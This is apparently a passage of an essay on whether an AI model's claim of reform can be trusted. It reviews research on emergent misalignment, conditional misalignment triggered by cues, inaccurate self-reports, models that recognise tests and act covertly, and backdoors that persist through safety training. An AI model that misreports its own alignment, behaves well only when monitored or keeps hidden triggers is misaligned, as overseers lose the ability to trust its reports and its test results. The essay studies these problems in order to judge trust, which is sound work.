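The friend should also ask where the claim of reform comes from. If the developer trained the chatbot to say that it no longer makes such mistakes, the chatbot is repeating the developer's claim. Hearing it from both the chatbot and the developer's website is then no stronger evidence than hearing it once. In that case, the developer's record of telling the truth about its products matters most.

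Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot can testify at all, because testimony arguably requires beliefs and intentions, which a chatbot may not have. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, mention two responses to this. Freiman and Miller call a chatbot's output "quasi-testimony", while Mallory argues that users engage in a kind of pretence that the output is testimony. The friend doesn't have to settle this, because he can rely on a source without trusting it in Baier's sense. But he can't treat a chatbot quite like a thermometer, since it may produce false statements in some conversations and true ones in others.

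Researchers can sometimes detect something like insincerity in a model. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Ariana M. (2026) trained models to give false answers. The models then stated those answers, but when given several options, they still assigned higher probabilities to the true ones. Nobody can measure a similar gap between what Dana says and what Dana believes.

A model is easier to study than Dana in other ways. Its developer can change its dispositions directly and can put a hundred identical copies in the same situation to see how often they misbehave. Dana's employer would have to wait years to see her face a hundred temptations, and each one might change her.

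But a model's good behaviour and its account of itself can mislead in ways that Dana's are less likely to. The model may recognise that it is being tested, and may encounter thousands of tests in training. Its developer can also train it to describe itself as reformed without changing much else. Dana could practise saying the same thing, but she would know that she was practising.

### From one kind of harm to others

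In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved language models (trained them further) on examples of insecure computer code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears in a model after training on a narrow harmful task. Further training meant to remove the behaviour is called realignment.

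Training on insecure code made some models less truthful about other subjects, an example of emergent misalignment. Someone who knows that a model has had such training therefore has a reason to doubt its answers about an unrelated subject such as pensions. A person's record is often less relevant to their truthfulness. An assault conviction, for example, is weak evidence about whether someone tells the truth.

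Training a model on false answers can also lead to other kinds of harmful behaviour. Ariana M. used false training answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of which had harmful content. In the mathematics experiment, the share of misaligned answers still rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent as the training answers became more wrong.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment occurred consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and that larger models were more prone to it. In most cases, stopping the training early prevented it while preserving over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. However, several of the studies below produced it in fairly small models using other training data. Narrow harmful training is therefore a reason to test a model more widely, but not proof that the model is generally dishonest.

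### Whether realignment works

Realigning a misaligned model often works very well, as measured by ordinary tests. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it to express unpopular tastes in art. Its average score across four tests of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49. They then retrained it on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions, or telling its own summaries of news articles from another model's. Each kind of retraining brought the score down to between 0.05 and 0.08.

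General knowledge questions don't obviously teach a model how to behave, so it is surprising that they could undo the damage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found something similar in three smaller models. Misalignment on a broad set of questions was low after most kinds of realignment training, regardless of how closely it resembled the harmful training.

Some quick recoveries may be largely an effect of the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the answers about the same length, most of the rapid recovery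 disappeared, and the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again.

This experiment shows that a model can look reformed for reasons unrelated to the content of its new training. It also means that further bad training may make a realigned model harmful again, which matters if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. It doesn't show that realignment is generally an illusion, because it used a single model and, in its main tests, one family of training data.

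### What models report about themselves

A model's reports about itself might reflect a change in its behaviour. In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, using all three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They fine-tuned some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Then they realigned each copy using the same questions with correct answers, or the same kind of tasks with secure code.

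They compared how the models behaved with what the models reported about themselves:

- Harmfulness: each model answered 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. It answered each prompt ten times, and the researchers counted only the most harmful answer, as judged by another copy of GPT-4.1.
- Intentions: each model chose between a harmful and a harmless option in imagined situations, such as one in which its actions might hurt somebody as a side effect.
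- Self-assessment: each model described itself on six scales, including good or evil, honest or dishonest, and harmless or harmful. It did so by choosing a word, by giving a number, by using a rating scale, and by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits.

The researchers did not show the models any examples of their own behaviour. Before the harmful training, the models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, chose no harmful intentions and rated themselves close to zero. The averages afterwards were:

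| Measure | Trivia, after harmful training | Trivia, after realignment | Code, after harmful training | Code, after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Averaged over all six scales, self-rated misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after realignment. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's self-description can be a useful signal of its behaviour. This is impressive because the training data consisted of trivia and code, with nothing about the model's character.

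However, the trivia models' descriptions of themselves improved much more than their behaviour did. After realignment, their self-ratings had fallen by 77 per cent for harmfulness and 90 per cent for harmful intentions, but the harmfulness of their answers had fallen by only 39 per cent. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because the behavioural score counts only the worst of ten answers. Still, the two smaller models, mini and nano, would have given much too favourable an answer to anyone who asked whether they had reformed. The harmfulness of their answers fell only from an average of about 0.67 to about 0.55, while the full model's fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

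Across all 15 versions of the models, self-assessment and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But these versions include the original models and the newly misaligned ones, which are easy to tell apart, so the high correlation doesn't show that a hearer can use self-assessment to tell whether realignment has worked.

Vaugrante and colleagues warn that their findings don't make self-reports sufficient for oversight, because a model capable of strategic deception might misreport its own misalignment even if it could detect it. They also accept that the models may have learned to call themselves misaligned as part of their new behaviour, without examining themselves.

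Self-reports were even less reliable in another experiment. For *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned separate versions of the model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when asked each question ten times, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 92 and 97 per cent of the questions respectively.

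The version trained on insecure code also tended not to pick its harmful answers as ones it would give. Asked which of two answers it was more likely to give, it picked its own 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful.

Suppose that a safe model always chooses the aligned description and, as in this experiment, half of the harmful ones do too. Choosing it then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety, so someone who thought a model equally likely to be safe or harmful should raise the chance that it is safe to 67 per cent. Choosing the misaligned description would be much stronger evidence, as Dana's failure to apologise would have been, and they could then be almost certain that the model was harmful.

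A model's description of itself also depends on how researchers ask. Three versions always called themselves aligned when choosing between two descriptions, but on a graded scale they rated themselves somewhat worse than the original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04.

### Good behaviour that depends on the context

In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training. They call this conditional misalignment. They studied three common ways of preventing or removing emergent misalignment:

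- Mixing: the developer combines the harmful training examples with harmless ones.
- Later training: the developer trains the model on harmless conversations after the harmful training.
- Inoculation prompting: the developer adds an instruction to the harmful examples that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, such as telling the model to play a malicious assistant. The hope is that the model will behave badly only when it gets such an instruction.

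The researchers asked the models open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and then repeated them with cues from the training. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. The rates of misaligned answers were:

| Intervention | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
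| Later training on 10,000 harmless examples (GPT-4o) | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompting on insecure code (GPT-4.1) | Little or none | Up to 31% |

The cues can be innocent. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. If the friend's chatbot had a similar fault, it might give sound advice about a teachers' pension fund and bad advice about a fishermen's pension fund.

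After inoculation prompting, some models misbehaved when told to be truth-seeking, or to be direct and honest. Another experiment used training that led models to take on the identity of Hitler under certain conditions, with an inoculation prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler without any such instruction. They nearly always did with the original instruction, and often did even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Asking a model to behave well could therefore trigger the behaviour the user wants to prevent.

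Later training is the intervention most like reform, because it comes after the harmful training, and it worked much better than the other two. On the same prompts with the coding cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time after training on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code, but only 0.41 per cent of the time after later training. The original model gave none. The remaining misalignment is easy to miss, since someone who asked 100 such questions would have about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned answer.

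These were small experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that all three interventions can still be worthwhile because they reduce misaligned behaviour overall. Some variations also helped. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions rather than another model's, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, down from 21.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples helped reduce the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

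Together with the self-report study, these results suggest that a model's statement that it has changed may be true only of conversations like the one in which it says so. A model asked in an ordinary chat may accurately describe how it behaves in ordinary chats, but not how it behaves elsewhere. Tagade and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then asked it who it was. Its answers looked almost normal until they told it to reply as Python text, which made its account of its identity much less stable. Its ability to recognise its own writing had also fallen to about chance, although its ordinary answers showed no sign of this.

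A developer could ask a model for self-reports in many contexts, including ones that resemble the harmful training, which would be much better than asking once. But choosing those contexts requires knowing which training examples caused the harm. Users rarely know what a model was trained on, and even the developer may not know if the harmful examples got in by accident.

A model that misbehaves whenever it meets a certain cue has not reformed by the definition used for Dana, however well it behaves otherwise. The friend might still get good advice from it about an ordinary pension, just as he could rely on Dana if she had given up only the kind of lie that mattered to him. But he has some idea of what tempts Dana, whereas he would have no reason to suspect that the word "fish" could make the model misbehave.

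### Tests that a model may recognise

A test can miss conditional misalignment if it doesn't contain the cue that triggers it. A model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. Vaugrante and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models behaved as expected when monitored and differently when not.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule. After the training, the models took covert actions less often in tests. They may have become less inclined to act covertly, better at recognising tests, or both.

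A fall in the rate of covert actions during tests could be misleading. Suppose a model acts covertly 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, researchers will observe covert actions in 8 per cent of all tests. If training teaches it to recognise 90 per cent of tests and changes nothing else, they will observe covert actions in 1 per cent. The observed rate will have fallen by seven-eighths, but the model will be just as likely as before to act covertly in a situation it takes to be real.

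Some models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can look there for signs that a model recognised a test, and examine the cases without them separately. If covert actions also became rarer in those cases, the training probably did more than teach the model to spot tests. This isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. More realistic tests also help, for the same reason that the rabbis sent the slaughterer to a town where nobody knew him. However, a model may meet tests so often in training that it treats an unusual real situation as another test.

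By testing many copies of a model, a developer can learn to within a fraction of a per cent how often it misbehaves in the situations tested. The developer still has to judge how similar those situations are to the ones users will create, and repeating the same tests won't help with that.

Harmful behaviour can also survive retraining. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers showed in 2024 that behaviour they had deliberately trained to appear only in response to a trigger could persist through several kinds of safety training, including training designed to provoke it. Ordinary faults may be easier to remove, but a developer shouldn't assume safety training has removed a fault just because the model no longer displays it in tests.

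### The developer as a witness

If neither the model's statements nor its test results settle the matter, the friend may have to depend on the developer, which usually knows the most about the fault but has a strong commercial interest in saying it is fixed. The best evidence is a report that includes results the developer would have preferred not to find. In 2025, for example, researchers studying Anthropic's training methods reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that the company had begun using it to train its Claude models. They also reported that ordinary safety training had removed misalignment from tests that resembled chats, but that up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks. Including the task results makes the claim about inoculation prompting more credible, because a company that only wanted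 to reassure customers could have published just the chat results. Outsiders could check only part of the report. Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on other models and found the weaknesses described above, but they had to assume what kind of training algorithm Anthropic had used. A developer that says it has repaired a fault should therefore let outsiders test the model from before and after the repair, and tell them enough about the harmful training to choose the right cues, so that they can check whether the repair worked.

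### Apologies from machines

Most users will never see such tests. They will see the machine make a mistake and perhaps apologise, and researchers have studied how this affects trust. In 2023 Rogers, Webber and Howard studied apologies by a robot that had deceived people. More recent experiments have looked at a robot that refused to help and at chatbots that made mistakes.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, each player called for help and the robot didn't come for 30 seconds. It told half the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust in it on a scale from 1 to 10:

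| The robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| That it was helping someone leave | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to limit the initial drop in trust, but by the end it had restored nearly all the trust lost. Perhaps the players were too annoyed at first to take it in. Each group had only 19 players, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

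In both versions of the game, the robot was helping someone leave the building, although the players couldn't see this. It was therefore equally trustworthy in both, and the players who heard only that it was busy trusted it less than it deserved. The experiment shows that an explanation can restore trust, but the players had no way to tell whether the explanation was true. A robot that had ignored the call for no good reason could have given the same one.

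Webb and colleagues describe a study in which Bai and Chen had a robot depart from a person's instructions and then explain why. The robot restored the most trust by blaming outside circumstances and the least by admitting a failure of integrity. In experiments with human wrongdoers, denying deliberate misconduct had a similar advantage. A developer that chose its robot's explanations by how much trust they restored would have a reason to make the robot blame circumstances even when they weren't the cause.

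Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert had a robot let people down several times and tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations, none of which fully restored trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that trust may not have had enough time to recover between failures. People might also reasonably discount a third apology, since the first two had evidently not led to any improvement.

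Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between apologies that a chatbot might give a user in three scenarios. The chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, invented an academic reference, or got the time of a booking wrong. Each apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the mistake, or an expression of sympathy for its effects. Participants preferred explanations overall, but preferred sympathy after the biased career advice. Some felt that blaming the bias on training data was an excuse. For the invented reference, participants had no clear preference.

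Participants were also more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the invented reference or the biased advice. This seems sensible, because confusing two time zones is a limited mistake, while a chatbot that invents one reference may well invent others.

The chatbot's explanation for the invented reference was that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them as it goes. This should have made Alice more cautious. If it is true, the cause of the mistake is still there, and the next reference may be invented too. The explanation is like Dana saying that she stole to pay gambling debts when she still gambles. It could help Alice decide what to check, but it is no reason to think that the chatbot has improved.

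The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a full apology, including accepting responsibility, feeling appropriate emotions and committing oneself to reform. A chatbot can easily produce the words for all twelve. Whether it can feel guilt is disputed, but even if it can, its commitment to reform is in doubt. If its mistake came from its weights and the conversation doesn't change them, its promise to do better won't help the next user unless the developer retrains it.

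Many participants seemed to understand this. When the researchers asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, participants described chatbots as programs that only follow their code in about 39 per cent of the explanations, and pointed to the people who make or use them in about 31 per cent. On that view, an apology from the chatbot comes from the wrong party, and Alice should want to hear from the company, preferably with evidence that it has fixed the problem.

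These experiments measure whether people trust a machine again or which apology they prefer, not whether that trust is justified. In the chatbot study, every apology came with a correct answer, and Alice always said she was satisfied. To test whether trust is justified, researchers would have to repair some machines and leave others faulty, give them all the same apology, and see whether users could tell which had been repaired.
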